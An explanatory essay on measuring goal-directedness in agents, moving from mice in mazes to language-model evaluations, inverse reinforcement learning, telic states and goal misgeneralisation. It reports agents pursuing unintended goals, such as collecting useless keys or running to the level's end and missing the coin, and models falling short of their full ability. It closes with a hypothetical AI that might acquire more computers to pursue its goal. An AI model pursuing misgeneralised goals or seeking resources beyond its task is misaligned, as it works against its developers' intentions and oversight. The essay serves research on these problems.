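Suppose the cheese in the maze is always the same piece of cheddar. The mouse gets cheese exactly when it gets this cheddar, so the goal of getting cheese and the goal of getting this cheddar predict the same behaviour, and both score 0.53 bits. More trials of the same kind would not distinguish them.

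To tell the goals apart, we need trials that distinguish between the cheeses. We can add trials with brie at one end and nothing at the other, and trials with cheddar at one end and brie at the other. The table shows how two mice might behave, and how each goal scores if all three kinds of trial are equally common.

| | Mouse that wants any cheese | Mouse that wants this cheddar |
|---|---|---|
| Cheddar or nothing | 90% to the cheddar | 90% to the cheddar |
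| Brie or nothing | 90% to the brie | 50% to the brie |
| Cheddar or brie | 50% to the cheddar | 90% to the cheddar |
| Score for "any cheese" | 0.35 bits per trial | 0.08 bits per trial |
| Score for "this cheddar" | 0.08 bits per trial | 0.35 bits per trial |

The wrong goal still scores above 0 because it fits some of the trials. Neither mouse averages 0.53, because each is indifferent in one kind of trial, so its choices there provide no evidence for its goal.

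The measure assumes that an agent chooses at random between tied outcomes, so broad goals score lower than narrow ones. Suppose a mouse can go to any of four rooms, two of which contain cheese, and it always goes to the nearer cheese. The goal "any cheese" gives each of the two cheese rooms at most a one-in-two chance. That is twice the one-in-four chance of a random choice, so the goal scores 1 bit. The goal "the nearer cheese" predicts the right room every time and scores 2 bits. But a mouse that wants any cheese and dislikes walking would behave the same way, and its goal would also score 2 bits if we included the dislike of walking in the utility function.

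MacDermott and colleagues found this effect in a simulation. An agent had to cross a grid to a goal square while avoiding a cliff, with a wind that sometimes blew it towards the edge. They enlarged the goal from one square up to four and scored an optimal agent at each size. The score for the agent's actual reward fell as the goal became larger and easier to reach. When they searched for the utility function over positions that scored best, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if it wanted only those.

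Adding detail to the list of outcomes can make the best-scoring goal fit better, since every utility function on the coarse list is also available on the finer one. Suppose a mouse goes left in every trial, wherever the cheese is. It scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese, but 1 bit for the goal of being at the left end. If utilities can depend on the agent's own actions, every agent that never acts at random gets the highest possible score, which is Shah's point about utility functions over histories. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this result by letting the researcher leave the actions out of the list. They therefore treat a score as evidence from the chosen variables only, so a low score may only mean that the researcher measured the wrong things.

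### One more proposition

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that choosing the right description is the hard part. The mouse's goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now, or claim it now and eat it later. They ask how, in general, we can tell whether an agent has a goal described by n propositions or one described by n + 1. For example, winning a tennis match and winning it in under an hour are different goals, but a player who wins in under an hour achieves both.

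Replacing a proposition causes similar trouble. Cream cheese may or may not count as cheese. If the goal is to obtain cheese, someone has to decide whether acquiring the legal rights to it counts. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score describes how well a system fits the model a researcher has chosen for it, and several models of the same system may be equally good.

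No experiment can isolate a single complete description of a goal. We could test whether the mouse wants this cheddar or any cheddar, and then whether it wants the cheddar only when it is hungry, or only in this maze. We could always add another proposition to the description, but we can run only a finite number of trials.

But we can still compare the goals on a stated list. Two observers who agree on the candidate goals, the possible actions and the trials will calculate the same scores. The mouse that wants any cheese is easier to predict if we assume it wants any cheese than if we assume it wants the cheddar. If an extra proposition would change what the agent does in some trial, we can run that trial. If it would make no difference in any situation the agent could face, our predictions will be just as good without it. Rajcic and Søgaard accept much of this. They don't think the measures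 are misguided, and ask only that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures where they are suitable.

They also raise two technical problems. In a maze without cheese, searching for cheese looks the same as wandering about, so the measure gives every mouse a score of 0. This is reasonable if the score measures evidence. Two mice are a harder problem. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the other may be asking the same question about it. The measure can't represent this mutual reasoning because it treats everything except a single agent as fixed or random. Models that can represent it quickly become too large to compute.

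One alternative is to look for the goal inside the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to identify a network's task from its internal numbers. The program did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks can pursue the same goal in so many different ways that there is no recognisable pattern to find. The evidence for such a broad conclusion is thin, because the networks were simple and the data artificial, and they admit that their choice of program may explain the failure.

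### Unable or unwilling

A mouse that goes the wrong way in 10% of trials may have a poor sense of smell, or it may not care much about cheese. It scores 0.53 bits either way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two explanations by asking how much of its ability an agent uses:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (best performance its abilities allow − random performance)

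Suppose a separate test shows that the mouse can identify the cheese end by smell only 90% of the time. Then it is doing as well as it can, and its score is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (0.9 − 0.5) = 1. If it can always identify the cheese end by smell, its score is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

Everitt and colleagues applied this to eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks in a simulated world. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%, so it needed to measure a block several times to get a good estimate of its height.

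To test how well a model could measure, they first asked it only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. The average height of the simulated towers was the best performance the model's abilities allowed.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In a harder task, which involved building two towers of similar height, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, said it should probably take more measurements, and carried on without taking them. Most models scored below 1 on tasks that involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still much worse than its measuring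 ability allowed.

A high score doesn't require a perfect result. In a task where the heights were known and the models had to plan and build the two towers, no model made the best towers every time, but the same two models still scored very high. GPT-4o could build almost any specified tower when that was its only task, but it did no better than the others when it also had to plan, so it scored lower.

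These models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so their ranking is out of date, but the method works for newer models. The method has its own problem with grain, because the ability it measures depends on how researchers divide a task into parts. It also assumes that a model tries harder on a short task than on a long one. The models ranked similarly across the tasks, which is some evidence that the scores reflect a stable property.

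Rajcic and Søgaard's extra proposition matters here too, because developers often train models to keep their answers short. A model that seems to pursue "build the tallest tower" only weakly may be fully pursuing "build a tall tower in a few steps". Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such background goals can compete with the stated one, as saving energy does for an animal, but they measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions.

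### From behaviour to reward

So far we have scored goals that someone proposed in advance. In inverse reinforcement learning, we start from the behaviour and try to infer which reward function the agent is maximising. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and found that many reward functions usually fit. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) restates Ng and Russell's main theorem, which translates a policy into a list of inequalities. These require that, in each state, following the policy is at least as good as taking any other action once and then returning to the policy.

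Suppose a mouse lives in a row of three places: left, middle and right. At each step it gets the reward of the place it is in, with a discount factor of 1/2, and it always moves right until it reaches the right end, where it stays. The inequalities then reduce to two:

- right ≥ middle
- middle + right ≥ 2 × left

The first condition means that the mouse gains nothing by leaving the right end for one step, and the second means that it gains nothing by waiting at the left end. Each row of the table satisfies both conditions.

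| Left | Middle | Right | What the mouse cares about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Only the right end |
| 0 | 0.9 | 1 | The right end, and the middle almost as much |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | The right end, and the left end a little |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | Nothing, since all the places are equally good |

We could watch this mouse forever without learning which row describes it. Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two parts, one of which is unavoidable. As with shopping records, indifference to everything could always explain the behaviour. The zero and unit of reward are also arbitrary, so Amin and Singh set the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1, which turns rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

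The rest of the ambiguity comes from watching the agent in only one environment. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose how actions lead from state to state can eliminate this ambiguity with a small number of experiments.

A simple case shows why a few experiments can be enough. Suppose we know that the left end is worth 0 to the mouse and the right end is worth 1, and want to find the value of the middle. We build a maze in which the mouse can either stay in the middle for good or press a lever that sends it permanently to one of the ends, with a 50% chance of each. If the mouse stays, the middle is worth at least 0.5, and in the next maze we raise the chance of the right end to 75%. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so after ten mazes we know the value to within about a thousandth. The traveller's lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam measured the value of Bangkok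 in the same way.

Amin and Singh show that when an observer can only choose from the mazes available, picking the one that would reveal the most at each step is close to the best strategy. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to reduce the ambiguity, aiming to predict what the agent would want in new tasks.

An agent's mistakes can also show how strong its preferences are. A perfect maximiser that takes brie over nothing doesn't show how much it likes brie. Suppose instead that a mouse follows the formula with β, and chooses cheddar over nothing 90% of the time and brie over nothing 60% of the time. The difference in utility is proportional to the logarithm of the odds, which is 2.2 for cheddar and 0.4 for brie. So the mouse's preference for cheddar over nothing is more than five times as strong as its preference for brie over nothing. *Identifiability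 in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, offers a way to resolve the ambiguity for agents that randomise in this way.

We can use these results to find rewards for a given set of states, but not to choose the states. Amin and Singh let the observer rearrange the connections between states, but the states stay the same. If "right end" covers both cheddar and brie, no maze built from the three places will show which cheese the mouse prefers. The observer must also assume that the mouse has the same reward function in every maze and always acts optimally.

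### Known goals and unknown beliefs

Even if we know an agent's goal exactly, we may be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this for an AI system that always maximises its expected utility. They assume that we can see this utility, and that the AI correctly predicts the effect of each action in the environment where we observed it.

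In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and wants to help as many patients as possible. Two in five patients have good blood pressure and the other three have poor blood pressure. Someone then gives every patient a drug that makes their blood pressure good. The AI has never seen this, so its choice depends on what it believes would happen to the three in five whose blood pressure has changed. The table shows two sets of beliefs that both fit everything the AI has seen.

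| Number of patients helped | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| The two with good blood pressure | 1 | 2 |
| The three with poor blood pressure | 1 | 1 |
| The same three after the drug, first set of beliefs | 0 | 2 |
| The same three after the drug, second set of beliefs | 3 | 0 |
| All five after the drug, first set of beliefs | 1 | 4 |
| All five after the drug, second set of beliefs | 4 | 2 |

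The AI will choose B if it has the first set of beliefs and A if it has the second. Its past behaviour is the same in both cases, so an observer can't rule out either choice.

In other cases, an observer can rule out some choices. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when this is possible if the change fixes certain variables at known values, as the drug does. Roughly, a choice is ruled out if some other choice would be better under every set of beliefs that fits the observations. Watching the AI in more environments reduces the number of beliefs that fit. But if we know only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, we can't rule out any choice from past behaviour.

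Prediction is even harder when we don't know the goal exactly. Suppose the AI is really pursuing its own idea of health, and we know only that when a patient has good blood pressure and a medical test shows they are healthy, the AI agrees at least 90% of the time. When we knew its goal, we could say that B's expected success rate, by the AI's own estimate, was at most 40 percentage points below A's, but now we can say only that it is at most 64 points below. If we know nothing about how the AI's goal is related to the test, the gap could be up to 100 points.

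Amin and Singh's observer avoids the problem of beliefs because the agent always knows how the new maze works. In a real experiment, the animal may not know this. If we move the cheddar and the mouse goes to the wrong end, it may have stopped wanting cheddar, or it may expect the cheddar to be in the old place.

### The frog and the fly

Philosophers of mind have long discussed a frog that raises the same question as the mouse. The frog flicks out its tongue at small dark moving things. In its pond these are nearly always flies, so it may be after flies or after small dark moving things. As with "cheese" and "this cheddar", the two goals predict its behaviour equally well until someone tests it with something that fits only one of the descriptions.

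We can separate them by moving small dark pellets past the frog. If it snaps at pellets as readily as at flies, "small dark moving things" predicts its behaviour better and gets the higher score. This doesn't settle the philosophers' question, because someone can still say that the frog is after flies and mistakes the pellets for them. A common argument for this view is that snapping at dark specks helped the frog's ancestors survive only because the specks were usually food. That argument depends on the history of frogs, and no record of this frog's behaviour includes that history.

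The two answers therefore use different standards. The description in terms of size, colour and movement is better for predicting the frog's next snap, but to say when the frog has made a mistake, we need a goal that it can miss even when it catches what it snapped at. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They would say that the mouse's goal depends partly on its environment, so we could not find the whole goal by looking inside the mouse.

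### Counting outcomes in bits

Yudkowsky proposed a different measure in 2008, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It scores a result rather than a policy. We rank all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, and count those that are at least as good as the one it achieved. We then divide this count by the total number of outcomes, which gives the chance that a random pick would do as well. The score is the number of times we have to halve 1 to get that chance:

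optimisation power = log₂(total number of outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the result)

An agent that achieves the best of 1,024 outcomes scores log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Suppose we refine the description by splitting the best outcome into four.

| Description | Chance of doing at least as well | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 equally likely outcomes, and the agent achieves the best | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
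| The best is split into four equally good outcomes, and we count all 1,027 as equally likely | 4/1,027 | About 8 bits |
| The same split, but the four share the original probability of 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| The four share the probability equally, the agent ranks them, and it achieves the best | 1/4,096 | 12 bits |

The agent loses 2 bits in the second row even though its behaviour is the same. Laplace's rule has the same problem. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* avoids the problem by using the probability each outcome would have if the agent did nothing or took some default action. Splitting an outcome then divides its probability among the parts, as in the third row.

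The extra 2 bits in the last row are justified if the agent cares which of the four outcomes it gets. If it doesn't, and an observer ranks them by some other preference, the agent will reach one of the four at random and score between 10 and 12 bits, about 10.9 on average, with anything above 10 due to luck.

Using default probabilities leaves us with the problem of assigning them. To do that, we already need to know how hard each outcome is to achieve, which is close to what we were trying to measure. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a commenter points out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so getting one should score differently in the two places. The commenter also imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but pressing the first scores far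 more bits.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure has a similar weakness, because it defines chance by counting actions. Suppose the cheese is always on the right and the mouse goes right 90% of the time. With two actions, left and right, it scores 0.53 bits as before. If we count "right along the wall" and "right down the middle" as separate actions, a random mouse goes right two thirds of the time, and the score falls to

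0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.667) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.333) ≈ 0.22 bits

Yudkowsky also asked how we can know an agent's preferences. He answered that a goal has to shorten our description of what happens. Without this requirement, we could toss a coin 30 times, say afterwards that a mind wanted exactly that sequence, and credit it with 30 bits of optimisation power. Stating which sequence the mind wanted takes 30 bits, the same as listing the tosses, so this goal doesn't shorten the description.

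This gives us a way to respond to Rajcic and Søgaard's extra proposition. Each proposition we add makes a goal longer to state, so it has to improve our predictions enough to outweigh the extra length. "This cheddar" is longer than "cheese", and the extra length isn't justified for a mouse that has only met one cheese. It becomes justified after enough trials in which the mouse ignores the brie. The test still depends on the language we use, since a goal that takes a sentence in one language may take a single word in another. But we count a goal's length only once, while the gain from better predictions adds up over trials, so the choice of language matters less as the record grows.

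## A corridor and a locked door: intermediate states as goals

An agent that plans also has to decide which differences between outcomes to keep track of. Suppose a woman can walk to a park by any of six routes. If she only wants to reach the park, she can treat all six as the same. If she also wants a coffee on the way, she has to distinguish the routes that pass her favourite café from the others.

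In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) use this example to argue that an agent's goals determine which states it needs. In reinforcement learning, programmers usually choose the states first and then attach rewards to them. Amir and colleagues start with the goal and derive the states from it. They credit the idea to Dharmakīrti, a seventh-century Buddhist philosopher who argued that we put things under one concept because they serve the same purpose. A thirsty person counts many different objects as cups because she can drink from any of them.

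### Telic states

Their theory is about histories of observations and actions, which they call experiences. Since chance affects what happens, a policy produces a probability distribution over experiences. A goal is a preference ordering over these distributions, a definition they take from Bowling and colleagues' work on the reward hypothesis. All the distributions that an agent finds equally good make up one telic state, from the Greek *telos*, "end" or "purpose".

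A telic state is therefore a cell of the partition that indifference creates, as in the café example, except that the cell contains distributions. It is not a single state of the world. If a hungry rat cares only about its chance of finding food, two policies that each lead it to food 80% of the time belong to the same telic state, even if one goes left and the other goes right. When the rat is thirsty, the same two policies may belong to different telic states.

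An earlier paper, *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2023), applies the idea to real rats. The rats sniffed an odour and poked their noses into one of two wells to get sugary liquid. One well gave a larger serving or a shorter wait than the other, and the difference changed during the session without warning. The researchers assumed that each rat's goal was a weighted sum of three things: large servings minus small ones, short waits minus long ones, and right-hand pokes minus left-hand ones. They looked for the weights that best matched its behaviour. The weights on size and speed were larger than those for simulated rats that chose at random, but the weight on side was not. A rat with equal weights on size and speed would be indifferent between one more large serving and one more short wait, so both records would belong to the same telic state.

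This method can find only goals made from the three chosen ingredients. The theory has a similar limit, because someone has to describe the observations and actions before the goal can group them. The walker can't separate the routes with coffee from the others if her map leaves out the café. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that they have moved the problem from states to the agent's senses and movements, and suggest that goals may shape these too.

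Telic states could be most useful for tasks that depend on a long history. Suppose a rat has to visit ten places in order, each within a set time of the last, before it gets food. A conventional list of states needs a yes-or-no entry for each place, which gives 1,024 combinations even without timers. The rat's goal divides the histories into only two groups, those that meet the conditions and those that don't. Amir and colleagues predict that agents using telic states would learn such tasks faster. But they assume the rat already has a detailed representation of its goal, and working out what earns the food is a large part of the task.

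### Inserting a state on the way

An agent may be unable to reach the telic state it most prefers. Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024), in *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, assume that an agent can change its policy only a little at a time, and they limit the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new policy and the old one. They call a set of telic states telic-controllable if the agent can reach every state in the set from its usual policy through changes that are each within this limit.

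If some state is out of reach, their algorithm changes the goal:

1. Find every telic state that the agent can reach from its usual policy.
2. For each state out of reach, find the distribution in it that is closest to the usual one.
3. Mix these two distributions, giving the distant one as much weight as the limit allows.
4. Create a new telic state from the distributions that the agent can't tell apart from this mixture, and rank it between the start and the target.
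5. Repeat until every state is within reach.

For example, an agent finds its way out of a maze in 10% of attempts and wants to succeed in at least 90%. If it changes only how often it succeeds, going from a success rate of p to a rate of q costs

q × log₂(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)) bits

Going from 10% to 90% takes about 2.5 bits. If the limit is 1 bit, the agent can get only to about 58%. The algorithm creates a new telic state around 58% and ranks it above the start and below the target. The step from there to 90% takes about 0.4 bits, so the agent can reach the target in two steps.

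The agent could have taken the same two steps before, but it had no reason to. It cared only whether its success rate was at least 90%, so it was indifferent between 10% and 58%. Likewise, the algorithm's search continues from a new policy only if that policy belongs to a telic state it hasn't reached yet. But the formal definition of telic-controllability allows several steps within one telic state, so by that definition the maze needed no new state.

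Amir and colleagues give chess as an everyday example. In the opening, checkmate is too far away to plan for, so a player does better to develop her pieces and control the centre. They call this a more granular goal, but it is an intermediate goal rather than a finer version of checkmate.

The algorithm also changes what the agent values. The agent was previously indifferent between the start and the middle, and now it prefers the middle. This helps as long as the middle leads to the target. If the middle stops leading there, the agent will still prefer it to the start, because the new ordering doesn't record why the middle was worth reaching.

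### Working through the corridor

Amir and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with an agent that starts at 0 and takes 30 random steps along a corridor. Its goal is to finish between 1 and 3, on the right, and to avoid the region between −3 and −1, on the left. Each step is drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so the final position has mean 30μ and standard deviation √30 × σ.

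The agent judges a policy by its margin, the probability of finishing in the right-hand region minus the probability of finishing in the left-hand one. It can detect only margins of at least 0.1 in either direction, so there are three telic states: policies that favour the right by at least 0.1, policies that favour the left by at least 0.1, and those in between.

The usual policy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The cost of changing to another policy, in bits per step, is

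cost = [ln(1 ÷ σ) + (σ² + μ²) ÷ 2 − 1/2] ÷ ln 2

The limit is 1 bit per step. The table shows what some policies achieve when the right-hand region is centred at 2 and at 2.5.

| Mean step | Standard deviation | Cost per step | Margin with the centre at 2 | Margin with the centre at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 | just below 0 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.01 bits | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.15 bits | 0.11 | 0.11 |
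| 1/12 | 0.5 | 0.46 bits | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Amir and colleagues report that moving the centre from 2 to 2.5 puts the right-hand region out of reach, and then show the algorithm inserting a state between it and the start. Their printed formula doesn't support this, because with the centre at 2.5, the policies in the last two rows both have margins above 0.1 and require less than half a bit.

Small changes have a large effect here because they add up over 30 steps. We could even move the centre of the region to 35. An agent with a mean step of 35/30 and the usual standard deviation would finish there about 14% of the time and almost never on the left. This would take 0.98 bits per step.

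The reported intermediate policy doesn't fit the formula either. Its mean step of 1.37 would take the agent to about 41, far past both regions. With its standard deviation of 1.15, it would also use about 1.4 bits per step, over the limit. The published figures may come from a different calculation. The algorithm could still be useful for targets that really are out of reach, but this example doesn't show that it is needed.

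The table illustrates the trade-off that Amir and colleagues describe between grain and the complexity of policies. If the agent could detect a margin of 0.05, the second policy, with a complexity of 0.01 bits, would be enough to reach the preferred telic state. If it could detect only margins of 0.2 or more, it would need something like the last policy, with a complexity of 0.46 bits. A finer grain puts the next telic state closer, so a smaller change of policy is enough to reach it, but the agent has to distinguish between policies whose results are almost the same.

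### Equal within a threshold

The problem of the thousand cups of coffee comes up again when an agent can't detect small differences. Amir and colleagues' general definition treats two distributions as equivalent if their chances of success differ by no more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a policy that succeeds 50% of the time is equivalent to one that succeeds 58% of the time, which is equivalent to one that succeeds 66% of the time. But the first and third differ by 16 percentage points, so they are not equivalent. Indifference of this kind isn't transitive, so it doesn't divide the policies into telic states.

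The corridor avoids the problem by using fixed cut-offs at margins of −0.1 and 0.1. We compare each policy with the cut-offs instead of with other policies, so it falls into one of three groups. Two policies in the same group as a third are always in the same group as each other. But the cut-offs separate margins of 0.09 and 0.11, which the agent supposedly can't tell apart, and group 0.11 with 0.9, which it could easily tell apart.

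The general algorithm still uses the threshold to create new states. In the maze, a threshold of 0.1 gives a new state that covers success rates from about 48% to 68%. It is unclear from the published steps where a policy that succeeds 75% of the time belongs, because it is better than every policy in the new state but not good enough for the target. In the corridor, Amir and colleagues compare each region's probability with the highest probability among the other regions, so no policy can belong to more than one preferred group.

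In the 2023 paper, Amir and colleagues respond to a related objection, that people's choices are sometimes intransitive. They argue that people learn about their options from limited samples, so a cycle may be due to chance. Someone who has tried each of three routes only a few times might well choose inconsistently among them. This could explain some observed cycles, but it doesn't fix the definition, because the 50%, 58% and 66% policies cause the same problem even when the agent knows the percentages exactly.

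### A key with and without a door

Holding a key is a simple example of an intermediate goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, goes for a key that opens nothing.

The model received a text map of the whole grid, with one symbol for each square, so it never had to search. It moved one square at a time towards a goal square. In the basic task, it made more mistakes when the grid was larger or had more walls. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model doesn't seem to rely on habits such as always heading right.

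The researchers then added keys. The prompt explained the symbols for a key and a door, and the model picked up a key automatically when it entered the key's square. The researchers ran about 100 attempts in each kind of grid.

| Grid | Reached the goal square | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| The key opens a door that blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| There is a key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
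| There are two equally short paths, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths, with no key | 75.5% | – |

When the key was necessary, the model always fetched it, opened the door and reached the goal. This shows that it can pursue an intermediate goal, but not whether it also values keys for their own sake. In the grid with no door, an agent that cared only about the goal square would ignore the key unless it was on the way. The model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistakes were moves towards the key, compared with about half of random moves in an open grid. But over 97% of its moves were optimal, so any detours were rare or short.

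The grid with two paths tests what the model does when both are equally good for reaching the goal square. A second goal could then decide between them without making the square harder to reach. If the model takes each path half the time when there is no key, 67.3% would be hard to explain by chance. But it may already favour one of the paths, and the main results don't include how often it took the same path without the key. The success rates of the two versions differ by about four percentage points, which could easily be chance.

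A weak second goal could explain both results. Suppose the model follows the formula with β that MacDermott and colleagues used to score the mouse, and that every useless key in the grid with no door required a detour. Values of 0.7 for a key and −2.3 for a detour, in units where β is 1, would give pick-up rates of 67% and 17%. This is weak evidence for a second goal, because we could match any two percentages by adjusting those two values.

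Arghal and colleagues suspect that the key distracted the model. The model learned from text, such as descriptions of games, in which keys usually matter, and its instructions may not fully suppress that association. The prompt's explanation of the key might also have suggested that the key was useful.

Further trials could help separate these explanations. If the key is a second goal, the model should pick it up less often as the detour gets longer. If the word "key" is the cause, calling the same object a pebble should remove the effect. A stable attraction to things called keys would produce both results. It is unclear whether we should call that attraction a goal or a habit, but we would predict the same behaviour in these grids either way.

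### Looking for the map inside the model

We can't tell from behaviour alone whether the model made a bad move because it was distracted or because it had misread the grid. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained small programs called probes to predict the contents of each square from the numbers inside the model.

Their best probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. Its estimates of where the model and the goal were located were less than two squares off on average, even in the largest grids, but it was much worse at finding walls. A simpler, linear probe was only 39% accurate in grids where the best one was 76% accurate.

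They then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the map the probe had recovered. On average, 82.5% of the moves were optimal on the recovered map. About 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the recovered map. In these cases, the model may have been heading for the goal but using an inaccurate map of the grid. Bellot and colleagues raised the same possibility about the medical AI.

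The 58% probably overstates how many mistakes come from false beliefs. The model has only four possible moves, and often two of them are equally good, so some wrong moves would by chance look right on an inaccurate map. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the recovered map did.

Another probe predicted the model's next move correctly 42% of the time before the model had reasoned about the grid, and 66% of the time afterwards. Before the reasoning, it predicted the next five moves correctly in 7% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. So the model's internal numbers contain some information about a plan. But when the researchers altered these numbers to move the goal or the agent on the map, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. They have not yet shown that the model uses the information the probes found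 in individual layers.

The analysis covers grids with a single goal, so it leaves the question about the key open, but the same method could help to answer it. If a probe trained to find the goal square also picked out the useless key, that would suggest the model treats the two alike. If the probe found the key without confusing it with the goal, distraction would be the more likely explanation.

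### Keys and chests

Researchers had already seen an artificial agent collect useless keys. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), the agent learned to move through mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

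Each key opens one chest. With three keys and six chests, every key leads to a reward, so "collect keys and open chests on the way" does about as well as "open chests". With six keys and three chests, three of the keys are useless, but in the test mazes the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of its time trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it had already collected.

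Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. This differs from a failure of skill, in which the agent would wander about or get stuck, and from a badly chosen reward, because the reward here was correct. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn goals that are simpler than the intended one or that give more frequent feedback, as collecting keys does.

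Their other examples have the same structure:

- In a game where the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, the agent later ran to the end and often missed a coin placed elsewhere. When the coin's position was random in just 2% of the training levels, it went for the coin much more reliably.
- An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so "yellow thing" described its goal better than "line".

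The coin game also shows that one program can contain two different mistakes. One part of the agent chooses moves, and another estimates how much reward to expect. The second part gave the highest values to positions next to the wall at the end. When the researchers made this wall passable, the first part moved the agent through it and kept moving it right, in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall.

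The earlier program learned to collect keys because they had been useful in training, while GPT-OSS-20B had no training in these grids and received its goal in a prompt. The program routinely collected all the keys before finishing with the chests, but GPT-OSS-20B usually ignored the key when there was no door.

### How many unusual mazes does training need?

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why a few unusual training mazes may not be enough. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the mazes and somewhere else in the remaining 1%, and the mouse can earn at most 1 in each maze. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average score may therefore produce this mouse. The same mouse fails most of the time when the cheese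 is usually elsewhere.

As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the mazes where the agent has the most regret, which is how far its score falls short of the best possible score. A mouse that goes to the corner regardless of where the cheese is has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it is elsewhere, so a program that looks for high regret will keep choosing mazes with the cheese outside the corner. They prove that if training gets within some small amount of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent will be within the same amount of the best score on any mixture of the available mazes.

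They tested this with two cheese tasks and a new version of keys and chests, which had 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test. In keys and chests and the task with cheese in the corner, ordinary training gave the right goal only when about 10% of the training mazes were unusual. In the other cheese task, where the mouse had to tell the cheese from a dish, 1% was enough. Methods based on regret needed fewer unusual mazes in most cases, and the best of them worked even when only one training maze in 100,000 was unusual.

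That method relied on a separate program that calculated the best possible score for every maze, which developers rarely have. Without the program, the researchers had to use the highest score the agent had achieved so far as an estimate. An agent seldom scores well by accident in mazes with many keys and few chests, so the estimate was too low and the method missed the mazes most needed for training. With this estimate, the method did worse than ordinary training on the keys and chests task.

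The approach also works only if someone can build the unusual mazes and reward the agent correctly in them. If no training maze separates the cheese from the corner, selecting mazes with high regret can't reveal the difference. One version of the method could still learn the right goal, but only because it was allowed to move the cheese when editing mazes.

### From one coffee to ten

So far, the new situations have been similar in scale to the old ones. Richard Ngo has asked what happens when an agent that learned its goal on a small scale can act on a much larger one. Suppose someone wants a coffee and could raise her chance of getting it by 1% by ordering ten. Even if she could easily afford ten, she would probably never consider it, because she thinks of her goal as "get a coffee" and not as "make it as certain as possible that I have coffee".

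Both descriptions fit almost everything she does on an ordinary morning. They predict different behaviour only when she has unusual means of making success more certain. Ngo raises the same question about an AI system that has earned rewards for solving mathematical problems and has never had a chance to acquire more computers. The system may have learned to solve problems by thinking about them or by any means available, and its training record fits both.

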